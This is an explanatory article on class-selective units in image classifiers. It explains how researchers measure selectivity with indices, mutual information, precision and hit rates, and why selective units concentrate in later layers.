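# Class selectivity in deep neural networks and its effect on human understanding of later-layer units

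## What is a class-selective unit?

A class-selective unit is a component of an artificial neural network that responds much more strongly, on average, to one class of input than to the rest. Most research on such units concerns image classifiers, which are networks that sort photographs into a fixed list of classes such as "goldfish" or "school bus". A post by Meta's AI researchers (Meta, 2020) described the simplest case, a neuron that activates for images of cats and not for other types of image, and reported that real classifiers contain neurons that respond most strongly to Labrador retrievers. These neurons are not designed but emerge as the network learns. They appeal to researchers because the class a neuron responds to seems to explain what the neuron does.

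### From pixels to class scores

AlexNet, whose 2012 results many people count as the start of modern deep learning, is small by present standards but shows the arrangement clearly. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes it layer by layer. A photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. The first layer has 96 filters, each a template of weights, 11 by 11 pixels in size, that the network moves across the picture four pixels at a time. At every stop, the network multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products. A large sum means the patch resembles the template, which might be a dark-to-light edge at a certain angle.

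One filter thus produces a map of sums, which are high wherever its pattern occurs. Researchers call this map a channel or a feature map and usually treat it as a single detector, or *unit*. In layers without a spatial arrangement, a unit is one neuron with one sum.

Each sum then passes through a simple function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. What comes out is the unit's *activation*. With *x* for the inputs, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant that the network also learns,

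activation = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*)

where *w*·*x* is the sum of products just described. To get one number per photograph from a channel, researchers commonly take the average or the maximum over its map. The cut at zero has a consequence for anyone who wants to know what a unit does not respond to. A photograph that narrowly fails to excite the unit and a photograph that contains the very opposite of its pattern both give the same reading, zero.

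The second layer applies the same operation to the maps of the first, so its filters can pick out combinations of edges, and later layers can combine those patterns in turn. Between some of its layers, AlexNet also has pooling steps that keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of a pattern matters less and less. The five convolutional layers are followed by two layers of 4,096 neurons each and an output layer of 1,000 units, one for each class in ImageNet, the collection of more than a million labelled photographs used in most of this research. ResNet-50, a deeper network that recurs in experiments on human understanding, has four large blocks of convolutional layers. The last block ends in 2,048 channels. The network averages each channel over the picture and passes the resulting 2,048 numbers directly to the output layer.

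The output layer is linear, which means that it only weights and adds. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the activations that reach it, then

score of class *c* = *b*(*c*) + *W*(*c*,1)·*a*₁ + *W*(*c*,2)·*a*₂ + …

and a last function, the softmax, converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose that some unit has an activation of 5 for a given photograph, that its weight towards "goldfish" is 0.8 and that its weight towards "Labrador retriever" is −0.2. The unit then adds 4 to the goldfish score and takes 1 off the Labrador score. Hundreds of other units add their own amounts, and the class with the highest total wins.

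During training, an algorithm adjusts all the weights so that the correct class gets a higher score. Only the output units are assigned a class from the start. The hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, have no assigned meaning, so if one comes to respond mainly to fish, someone has to discover that afterwards.

### The class, the feature and the unit

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a later-layer neuron that is selective for fish scales, a class-specific pattern. Photographs of fish activate it most, and photographs from other classes, such as dogs, activate it least. Calling it a "fish unit" conflates three different things.

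The *class* is a label that people have attached to a whole photograph, such as "goldfish" or "tench". (ImageNet has no single class "fish", so strictly speaking the unit is selective for a group of related classes.) The *feature* is a visual pattern somewhere in the photograph, here a texture of small, shiny, overlapping plates. The *unit* is a channel in the network whose activation rises when the texture is present. Classes, features and units do not necessarily correspond one to one.

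A unit that detects fish scales may not respond to every fish, and it may respond to other things. It may stay at zero for a goldfish in a murky pond whose scales are blurred. Artichokes, chain mail and tiled roofs are also ImageNet classes, and all of them show overlapping plates. Whether they excite the unit depends on exactly what it detects, since a tiled roof has the curved outlines of scales but not their wet sheen. The unit's average response to fish could still be far above its average response to everything else, and class selectivity compares only these averages. Researchers express it as a score from 0 to 1. A high score for this unit would be correct, but it would not show that the unit detects scales.

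### Finding out what excites a unit

Researchers usually characterise a unit by running a large set of photographs through the network, ranking them by how strongly they activate the unit, and looking at the top of the list. The top photographs are the unit's *maximally activating images*. Researchers often show the bottom of the list as well, for contrast. For example, Colin and colleagues ranked images from ImageNet's validation set for each neuron they studied, then showed people nine photographs drawn at random from the top 150 beside nine from the bottom 20. For the fish-scale unit, nearly all of the nine top photographs would be of fish.

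This method is quick and requires no theory of what the unit does, but it samples only the extremes. The validation set holds 50,000 photographs, so the top 150 are 0.3% of them. The bottom of the ranking is partly meaningless because the ReLU sets all negative values to zero. In one AlexNet unit that Gale and colleagues examined, more than four-fifths of the photographs gave an activation of exactly zero, so the unit's "least exciting" images are an arbitrary selection from those tied at zero.

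The alternative is to synthesise an image. A program starts from an arbitrary picture, calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. On its own, this procedure tends to produce noisy patterns that people cannot interpret. Gale and colleagues therefore used a second network that generates realistic images, and searched for inputs to that network whose output images activated the target unit. They ran 200 steps per image and generated 100 images per unit. Earlier work had found a hidden AlexNet unit whose synthesised image looks like a lighthouse.

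In principle, image synthesis can separate features that always occur together in photographs, such as a fish's scales and the rest of its body, but a generator trained on real photographs may well produce the whole fish anyway. The lighthouse example was also unusually clear. Gale and colleagues asked volunteers whether a unit's synthesised images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the viewers said yes for 59% of the output units, but for only about 4% of the units in the last convolutional layer.

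### Several features in one unit

Some units, called *polysemantic units*, respond to several unrelated features. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early Google image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation of such units is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units, in overlapping sets. The overlaps cause little trouble as long as the features seldom occur in the same picture, but anyone who looks at one unit by itself sees a mixture of features.

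If that is correct, it is natural to study combinations of units. A *dictionary element* is a weighted combination of units, or equivalently a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A method such as a sparse autoencoder learns these elements so that each ideally represents one feature. For example, if fish scales affect the activations of thirty units, none of them devoted to fish, the hope is that one element would combine those effects.

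Researchers now disagree about how much superposition there is. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of InceptionV1 that Cammarata and others had made famous, and argued that the standard examples of superposition in vision were mistakes. Cammarata now argues that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Newsroom America (2026) reported objections to the essay, including one from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

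The V shape example shows that a neuron with two preferred classes may respond to only one feature, whoever is right about superposition in general. The neuron looked like it responded to a mixture because the people who examined it sorted its images by object, and cats and cars are unrelated as objects.

### From the visual cortex to artificial networks

The habit of asking what a single unit responds to comes from neuroscience. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from individual cells in the visual cortex of cats. They projected circular spots of light and dark onto the retina, and for hours nothing happened. Then, as they slid a black dot into the instrument, a cell "went off like a machine gun", as *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel. The cell was responding to the faint, moving line of shadow that the edge of the glass slide cast on the retina, not to the dot.

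Hubel and Wiesel then described a hierarchy in which cells at later stages respond to more specific patterns, over a wider area of the retina. In 1972, Horace Barlow proposed that perception depends on a rather small number of active neurons within a large and mostly silent population. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* connects this proposal with "trigger features", the key patterns that single neurons respond to. The extreme version of the idea was already known as the "grandmother cell". Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the name to a joke that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In the joke, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother and removes them from a patient, who can then no longer conceive of his own mother. The surgeon next turns to grandmother cells. Unknown to Lettvin, the Polish neurophysiologist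 Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons.

Some evidence for this idea later came from Gross's own laboratory, which found cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands and faces. Decades later, researchers recording from electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients found the well-known "Jennifer Aniston neuron". According to Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, it responded to seven different pictures of the actress and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places.

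That is highly selective, but a recording session covers only about a hundred pictures, and a cell that stays silent for 80 of them may respond to thousands of others. Such neurons have also fired for Aniston's co-star Lisa Kudrow. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that each neuron in the region helps represent between 50 and 150 people or objects, which they treat as an upper bound. Gross had noted that even the most selective face cells in monkeys usually fire weakly to a variety of faces. Most neuroscientists came to prefer sparse coding, in which a small group of cells represents each thing and each cell belongs to several groups. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, observes that neuroscientists never disproved the grandmother cell and have mostly forgotten it.

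Artificial networks raise the same question about selectivity as the brain. Kunihiko Fukushima based his 1979 neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, on Hubel and Wiesel's account of the cortex. Selectivity is much easier to study in such a network than in a brain, because researchers can record every unit's response to every image, but findings have still been mixed. Some researchers have reported hidden units that act as object detectors. Gale and colleagues' group had earlier found units perfectly selective for a single letter or word in small networks that recall lists, but when they looked for comparable units in AlexNet, they found nothing close.

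### An obvious class and an unknown feature

One AlexNet unit in their study shows why the question is hard to settle by inspection. Of the 60 photographs that excite it most, 59 are Monarch butterflies, which makes it look like a Monarch detector, but its activation is exactly zero for 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs. Gale and colleagues concluded only that it responds to "some (unknown) features" that are more frequent in Monarchs than in other classes. Those features could be the orange against black, or the white dots along the edge of the wing. Gross's laboratory had the same problem half a century earlier with at least three cells in the monkey's temporal cortex. Photographs of things such as faces and trees excited these cells more than the standard test patterns did, but "the crucial features of these stimuli were never determined", according to a 1972 passage reproduced in *Face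 Neurons*.

We know that the fish-scale unit detects scales only because the example stipulates it. A researcher who found such a unit in a real network would have a row of photographs of fish. These would show scales, but also fins, round lidless eyes, and often water or an angler's hands. A unit that responded to any one of these features could produce much the same row of photographs and the same high selectivity for fish. The researcher could easily identify the unit's preferred class without knowing which feature it detects.

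## How is class selectivity measured?

The usual score is the *class selectivity index*. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from indices that neuroscientists use for single brain cells. It compares a unit's average activation for its preferred class with its average activation for everything else:

SI = (m_top − m_rest) / (m_top + m_rest)

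Both numbers come from averaging a channel's activations, first over the positions in its map and then over all the test photographs of each class. For a network with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this gives each unit 1,000 class means. The highest is m_top, and the average of the other 999 is m_rest.

A unit with the same mean activation for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. For a dead unit, which never responds, the formula would divide zero by zero. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) therefore adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which gives such units a score of 0.

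If a unit averages 3.0 for goldfish and 0.1 for the other 999 classes, its index is 2.9/3.1, or about 0.94. The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, which is 30 to 1 here. A ratio of 3 to 1 would give 0.5. If ten of the other classes instead average 2.0 and the remaining 989 average about 0.08, the ten add 20 to the total and the 989 add about 80, so the average over the 999 is still about 0.1. The index is still about 0.94, but the unit now responds strongly to eleven classes. It could respond strongly to fifty and have the same index if the means for the remaining 950 were close to zero.

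The other two averages also lose information. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer the maps have 13 by 13 positions, so a strong response at one position gives the same average as a response 169 times weaker at every position. A unit can also have a high mean for a class without responding to most of that class's photographs. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, illustrated this with made-up data for ten classes of 100 images. A unit that responded to only one image scored 1, as did a unit that responded to every image of one class and to no others. Another unit was highly active for every image, but 0.1 more active for one class than for the others. It scored only 0.06, although a threshold could have separated that class perfectly.

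### Mutual information

Morcos and colleagues knew that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low index, so they repeated their analyses with *mutual information*. This quantity measures how much uncertainty about the class disappears, on average, once we know the unit's activation:

I(class; activation) = H(class) − H(class | activation)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With 1,000 equally common classes, H(class) is about 10 bits.

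The class selectivity index and mutual information can rank units in opposite orders. A unit that is on for every goldfish and off for everything else has an index of 1, but its mutual information is only about 0.011 bits. It is off for 999 photographs in 1,000, and learning that a photograph is not a goldfish hardly narrows down what it is. A unit that is on for half of the classes and off for the other half has an index of only 0.33, but its mutual information is 1 bit.

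This happens in real networks too. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Batch normalisation lowered the units' class selectivity and raised their mutual information.

Mutual information does not show which classes a unit distinguishes. A unit that is silent only for goldfish has the same mutual information as one that is active only for goldfish, and goldfish cannot be identified as the class from that value alone.

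### Precision, hits and false alarms

An older measure starts from the maximally activating images. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and cut out the region responsible. Online workers then named a common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit it. A unit's *precision* is the percentage of images that did fit. Around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, the threshold Zhou and colleagues used for further analysis.

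A theme in this procedure could be "car", but also "blue" or "vertical lines". Later researchers replaced the workers with class labels and defined precision as the largest share of a unit's top images that belong to a single class. This is cheaper, but it changes which units score highly. ImageNet has separate classes for more than a hundred dog breeds, so a unit that responded to dogs' faces in general could have a precision near 100% with human raters and a few per cent with class labels.

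Precision also ignores every image below the cut. *Hit rates* and *false-alarm rates* are more informative because they take every image into account. We say that a unit "fires" on an image when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. The hit rate is the share of the class's images on which the unit fires, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images on which it fires.

When a class is rare, a unit can have a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate but still have low precision. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class. If a unit fires for 40 of the 50 goldfish photographs, its hit rate is 80%. If its false-alarm rate is 0.5%, it also fires for about 250 of the other 49,950 photographs. Only 40 of the 290 photographs for which it fires show goldfish, so its precision is about 14%. In a test set where half of the photographs showed goldfish, the same two rates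 would give a precision above 99%, because precision depends on how common the class is as well as on the unit.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate combines the two without this problem. The resulting score, called *informedness*, is 0.795 for the goldfish unit. However, informedness does not show the absolute number of false alarms, and most of the 290 photographs show something other than goldfish.

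### Re-measuring AlexNet

Gale and colleagues (2019) applied several of these measures to the same units. They ran about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through a pretrained AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. The hidden units came from the last convolutional layer (233 units) and the two 4,096-neuron layers that follow it (2,738 and 2,239 units). To measure precision, the researchers counted the classes among the 100 images that activated each unit most.

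They also introduced a stricter score, *top-class selectivity*, which is the percentage of photographs in the top class that activate the unit more than any photograph from another class does. A score of 100% means that every photograph in the class meets this condition, which is the "grandmother cell" case.

| Mean over units | Last convolutional layer | First 4,096-unit layer | Second 4,096-unit layer |
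|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index, top class | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Class selectivity index, second class | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Precision, top 100 images | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Top-class selectivity | below 0.25% | below 0.25% | below 0.25% |

An index of 0.84 means that the top class excites the average unit over ten times as much as the rest, yet almost nine in ten of that unit's top images come from classes other than the most frequent one. Both can be true for the same reason as in the eleven-class example. When Gale and colleagues recomputed the index as if the class with the second-highest mean were the preferred one (second row), it hardly fell. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most frequent class among its top images was orangutans, with 14%.

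The preferred class also corresponded poorly to what people saw. When at least 80% of viewers agreed that a unit's synthesised images showed some object, the researchers compared the name viewers gave with the class with the highest index. The two never matched in the last convolutional layer, although only about eleven units qualified. They matched for 19% of the qualifying units in the first 4,096-unit layer and for 95% of the output units, whose classes we know.

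Top-class selectivity has the opposite fault and can understate how selective a unit is. The output unit for "goldfinch" scored only 8.4% before the softmax, even though it gave nearly all goldfinches a higher activation than most other photographs. A few strong responses to other birds are enough to lower the score sharply. Since a unit trained to detect goldfinches can score this low, a low score for a hidden unit is weak evidence against selectivity. Gale and colleagues accepted this and called for better measures.

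In their 2020 paper, Gale and colleagues used hit and false-alarm rates. Besides the AlexNet units, they examined units that other researchers had described as object detectors, including bus detectors, in two deeper classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The most selective units missed many members of their class or fired for many non-members, and often did both. The Monarch butterfly unit is typical in that it stays at zero for some Monarchs. Gale and colleagues concluded that the hidden layers of such networks do not contain object detectors, since a detector should respond whenever its object is present and only then.

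Some of the figures behind this conclusion look worse than they are. The "false alarm rate" above 99% in the 2020 paper is the share of photographs above the threshold that do not belong to the class (one minus precision). For the hypothetical goldfish unit, this share would be 86%, while its false-alarm rate in the ordinary sense is 0.5%. The missed Monarchs are stronger evidence, because a hit rate does not depend on how rare the class is.

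### Useful without being a detector

A unit that is unreliable as a detector can still help the network a great deal, because the output layer adds up contributions from thousands of units. Each unit only needs to make some classes more likely and others less likely. Before we look at the goldfish unit, the odds that a photograph shows a goldfish are 1 to 999. The unit fires for 80% of goldfish photographs and 0.5% of others, so its firing multiplies the odds by 160. The new odds are 160 to 999, which is the 14% probability from before. If a second unit with the same rates also fires, and its mistakes are independent of the first unit's, the odds rise by another factor of 160 and the probability reaches 96%. Two units can therefore be reliable together even if neither is reliable alone, though the gain would be smaller with real units because they share many of their mistakes.

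Gale and colleagues accept that hidden units follow features that correlate weakly with a class, but they object to calling such units detectors of the class. Their hit rates show that they are right about the units they measured, since a unit that gives zero for dozens of Monarchs is a poor Monarch detector. Such a unit may still respond to a specific feature, though. For example, a unit that responds to white dots on a dark edge would miss every Monarch with folded or hidden wings, even if it detected the dots very well.

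The choice of measure also affects later experiments. Gale and colleagues suggested that flaws in the index may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found in their ablation experiments that highly selective units were no more important than others.

### Which measures pass a simple test?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring how well a concept describes a unit. They started with a concept that fit the unit, such as the known class of an output unit. They then either removed half of the concept's labels at random, making it too narrow, or doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, making it too broad. Either change should lower the score.

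Most measures failed. Zhou and colleagues' precision, the share of a unit's top images that fit the concept, never fell when the labels doubled. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure "recall" because they treat the unit's firing as the fact to predict.) If a unit fires for dogs and cats, for example, its top images are all pets and therefore all animals, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". The hit rate has the opposite flaw, because it gives "dog" a perfect score even though the unit also fires for cats. It fell for only 46% of the units when half of the labels were removed.

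The numerator of the class selectivity index, the difference between a unit's mean activation with and without the concept, fell for only 60% of the units in that test. The cause is again rarity. If a unit averages 3.0 for both goldfish and tench and 0.1 for the other 998 classes, adding tench to the "rest" raises m_rest only from 0.100 to 0.103, which barely changes the difference or the index. The index therefore barely distinguishes a unit for several kinds of fish from a unit for one kind.

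Five measures passed both tests. One was the plain correlation between activation and label, which was also the best at matching units to their known concepts. Another was intersection over union, which is the number of images that both show the concept and make the unit fire, divided by the number that do at least one. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. The outcome also depends on sampling, since correlation failed when they took half of the images from the 0.2% that most activated the unit, a common way to save effort.

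### Units that go below zero

The index assumes that activations are never negative. ReLU guarantees this, but many current models are transformers, whose units can usually take negative values. If m_top is 3.0 and m_rest is −0.5, the index is 1.4, above its supposed maximum. If m_rest is −3.0, the denominator is zero.

Leavitt and Morcos encountered this problem in convolutional networks with "leaky" ReLUs, which let small negative values through. They subtracted the unit's lowest activation before computing the index, which makes the score depend on one extreme value. For a unit with means of 3.0 and 0.1, the index is 0.57 if the lowest activation is −1 and 0.22 if it is −5.

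Recent work on transformers mostly uses other scores. One of these, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two mean activations by a standard deviation, which is always positive. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses it to find units in a vision-language model that respond more to a target class than to neutral inputs. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) also standardises the difference, but takes the absolute values of the activations first. An activation of −5 then counts the same as one of +5, so a unit that is strongly positive for one kind of prompt and strongly negative for another can look unselective.

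Rankings avoid the problem because adding a constant to every activation leaves the order unchanged. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by a unit's activation and computes the average precision for a concept. For each sentence that has the concept, it calculates the share of sentences up to and including that one that have it, then averages these shares. If three such sentences stand at ranks 1, 2 and 6, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the score is 0.83. Average precision is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, another of the five measures that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, but it still scores only one concept at a time.

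Entropy can show how many concepts share a unit. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) used how often each feature occurred for a neuron to compute the entropy of 24,576 neurons in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. A neuron that fired for only one class would have an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fired equally often for eleven classes would have about 3.5 bits. The class selectivity index can give both neurons the same score.

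### Measures without class labels

None of the label-based scores identifies the feature a unit responds to. They are all calculated from the unit's activation for each photograph and the photograph's label, so they cannot distinguish a unit for fish scales from a unit for fish eyes if the two respond alike. Adding labels for "scales" and "eyes" would help only if the dataset included photographs that show one without the other. Zhou and colleagues' original procedure comes closer to identifying the feature, since workers saw the region responsible for the activation and could name a texture, but its precision score measures only whether the images fit that name.

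Some newer measures don't need labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a score for how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other. A separate image model, DINOv2, rates the similarity of every pair of images, and pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit get more weight. The method first rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, so it can handle negative activations. In a study with 1,000 questions, people saw image sets for two units and chose the set that was more focused on one thing. Their choices agreed with the score in 79% of cases, and in 56% when the two scores were nearly equal.

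However, resemblance depends on who or what judges it. If Cammarata is right that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape, it responds to a single feature, but a model that rates cats and cars as dissimilar would give it a low score. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) does not use an outside judge. It describes each image by the dictionary elements that are active for it, then scores an element by how many active elements are shared among the images that excite it. Photographs of fish would share elements for water, fins and scales, so a high score would not show which of these the scored element responds to.

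In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have no agreed working definition of a unit with a single meaning. For vision transformers, they showed GPT-5.4 each unit's top 20 images, with maps of where the unit was active, and asked whether these reflected one coherent visual feature. The maps could help distinguish scales from water, but would help much less with two features in the same place, such as the outline of the scales and their wet sheen.

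## Why are class-selective units concentrated in later layers?

Class-selective units are rare in the first layers of an image classifier and common in the last ones. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, followed the change through VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. They used an index of their own, based on the 100 image patches that activate a unit most. If these patches come from M different classes, the index is

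(100 − M) / 99

so it is 1 when all the patches come from one class and 0 when each comes from a different class. A hundred random ImageNet photographs would cover about 95 classes and score about 0.05.

Rafegas and colleagues found almost no class selectivity in the shallow layers. In the third layer, about 5% of the units were quite selective, and a few had a selectivity index close to 1. In the fifth layer, more than half of the units scored above 0.6, meaning their top 100 patches came from fewer than about 40 classes, and a fifth of the layer's units had fewer than 20 classes. The share of units that preferred a particular colour fell with depth, from about 40% in the first layer to 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers.

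The trend has exceptions, such as a second-layer unit selective for digital clocks. Like precision based on class labels, the index understates the selectivity of units that respond to groups of related classes. A unit that responded equally to all dog breeds would score only about 0.33, so the deeper layers may be more selective for such groups than these figures indicate.

Selectivity also tends to be higher in later layers in other networks and when measured with the usual class selectivity index. Gale and colleagues measured a much higher mean index in AlexNet's last two hidden layers than in the convolutional layer before them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that average selectivity in ResNet-50 stays high in the last block throughout training but falls back in the earlier blocks after the first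 few passes through the data.

Part of the explanation is that units in later layers receive input from a larger area of the image. In VGG-M, a first-layer unit receives a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, and the patch grows to 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels across in the next four layers. A patch that small in the first layer can show an orange edge, but it isn't enough to distinguish between goldfish and oranges, which are both ImageNet classes.

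### Matching units to labelled regions

Class labels are poorly suited to describing units that respond to edges or colours. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) therefore compared units with 1,197 concepts of six kinds: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. They assembled a dataset, Broden, in which people had outlined most of these concepts pixel by pixel, so a picture of a cat might have separate labels for the cat, its leg and the colour black.

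The method measures how well each unit outlines a concept. It finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image, marks the region above that threshold, and compares it with the labelled region for each concept. The score is again intersection over union, but it counts pixels across the dataset instead of whole images. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "fish" covers 4,000, and 400 pixels are in both, then the two regions together cover 4,600 pixels and the score is 400/4,600, or about 0.09. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of its best concept if the score exceeds 0.04, so a "fish detector" can miss most of the pixels labelled "fish". They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

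To check the labels against human judgement, they used an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, whose units people had already described in short phrases. New raters saw 15 images for a unit, with the most activating regions highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of them. The phrases included both the human descriptions and the automatic labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, gives the results by type of concept. The counts below leave out a few units for materials.

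| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Units for colours or textures | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| Units for parts, objects or scenes | 2 | 26 | 137 | 158 | 151 |
| Raters accept the human description | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Raters accept the automatic label | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

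Nearly all of the interpretable units in the first layer respond to colours or textures, compared with less than a fifth of those in the fifth layer. Agreement among people is also highest in the fifth layer, at 91%. Bau and colleagues infer that people recognise and agree on objects and parts more easily than on shapes and textures. The breakdown by type supports this only in part. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 90% of the descriptions of object units, but 96% for texture units and 100% for the dozen colour units. In the first layer, they accepted 68% for texture units. Something about the later units seems to make them easier to describe, whatever they respond to.

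This network's classes were scenes, so a unit for lamps or beds does not correspond to a class. Such a unit would still respond more to bedrooms than to beaches, and 21 of the fifth-layer units matched whole scenes. The progression is therefore related to class selectivity but not identical to it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also found this progression in the deeper networks VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

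They also showed that what fifth-layer units detect depends on the task. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept and the rest changed. A unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls, and two other dog units became units for horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as pastures and corrals.

### How the loss acts on a unit

Training changes the weights so as to reduce a quantity called the loss, and for classifiers this is usually the *cross-entropy loss*. For one photograph it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Writing s_c for the score of class *c* and using the definition of the softmax,

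L = −log p_correct = −s_correct + log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The derivative of the second term with respect to s_c is exp(s_c) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is just the predicted probability p_c. The first term adds −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. With y_c equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise,

∂L/∂s_c = p_c − y_c

A unit in the last hidden layer with activation *a* adds w_c·*a* to the score of each class. Its effect on the loss is therefore

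∂L/∂a = Σ_c (p_c − y_c)·w_c

When the value is negative, a higher activation would reduce the loss, so training raises the activation for photographs like this one. When the value is positive, training lowers the activation.

Take a unit in a network with three classes, with output weights (2, −1, −1) and predicted probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the photograph shows class 1, the sum is

(0.5 − 1)·2 + 0.3·(−1) + 0.2·(−1) = −1.5

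and training raises the activation. If it shows class 2, the sum is

0.5·2 + (0.3 − 1)·(−1) + 0.2·(−1) = +1.5

and training lowers it. The result for class 3 is also +1.5.

The gradient is the unit's average output weight, Σ p_c·w_c, minus its weight for the correct class. The average counts each class in proportion to its predicted probability. Here the average is 0.5, and only class 1 has a weight above it.

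Training also changes the unit's output weights. The gradient for w_c is (p_c − y_c)·*a*. If the unit has an activation of 3 for the photograph of class 1, the gradients for its three weights are −1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, so training increases the weight towards class 1 and decreases the other two. A unit that responds somewhat more to one class therefore gets output weights that favour that class, and those weights cause training to strengthen the unit's preference for it.

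However, the formula does not limit a unit to one class. Suppose its weights are 2 for goldfish, 2 for tench and −1 for Labrador retrievers, and the predicted probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The gradient is −0.3 for an image of a goldfish and +2.7 for an image of a Labrador. Training strongly suppresses the unit for the Labrador but does little to reduce confusion between the two fish, because the unit adds the same amount to both of their scores. At the start of training, when the weights are random, about half of ImageNet's classes have a weight above the unit's average. Much of the narrowing to fewer classes presumably comes from the images, because related classes share patterns such as scales or fur, while 500 random classes share hardly any pattern that other classes lack.

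In a network like AlexNet, units in earlier layers have no direct connection to the class scores. The gradient for such a unit is the sum of the gradients of the units it feeds in the next layer, each multiplied by its connection weight. A unit for orange edges may feed later units for goldfish, tigers and basketballs. Training on photographs of all three classes then pushes its activation up, which dilutes the push for any one class. The pressure to respond to particular classes is therefore most direct in the last hidden layer.

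### Class information builds up with depth

A *linear probe* measures how well a layer's activations separate the classes. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a trained network and trained a separate linear classifier to predict the class from one layer's activations. Like the network's own output layer, the probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so it succeeds only if the classes are already *linearly separable*, meaning that such sums are enough to tell them apart.

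On ResNet-50, the probe's error on new images fell from 99% for the raw pixels to 88%, 76%, 51% and 31% at the ends of the four blocks. Some of this improvement could come from later probes having more inputs, because Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image, which left 256 inputs for the first block and 2,048 for the last. The extra inputs cannot explain all of the improvement, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% within the third block, where the number of channels is constant.

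Later layers represent classes in a more linearly separable form, but they contain no more information about the class than earlier layers, because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. Alain and Bengio point out that the loss acts directly only on the last layer, so the separability of the layers before it is a by-product. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) also reports that separability increases towards the output, and its results suggest that the labels matter. A pretraining method that ignores the labels did not make the hidden layers more separable, while later training with labels quickly did.

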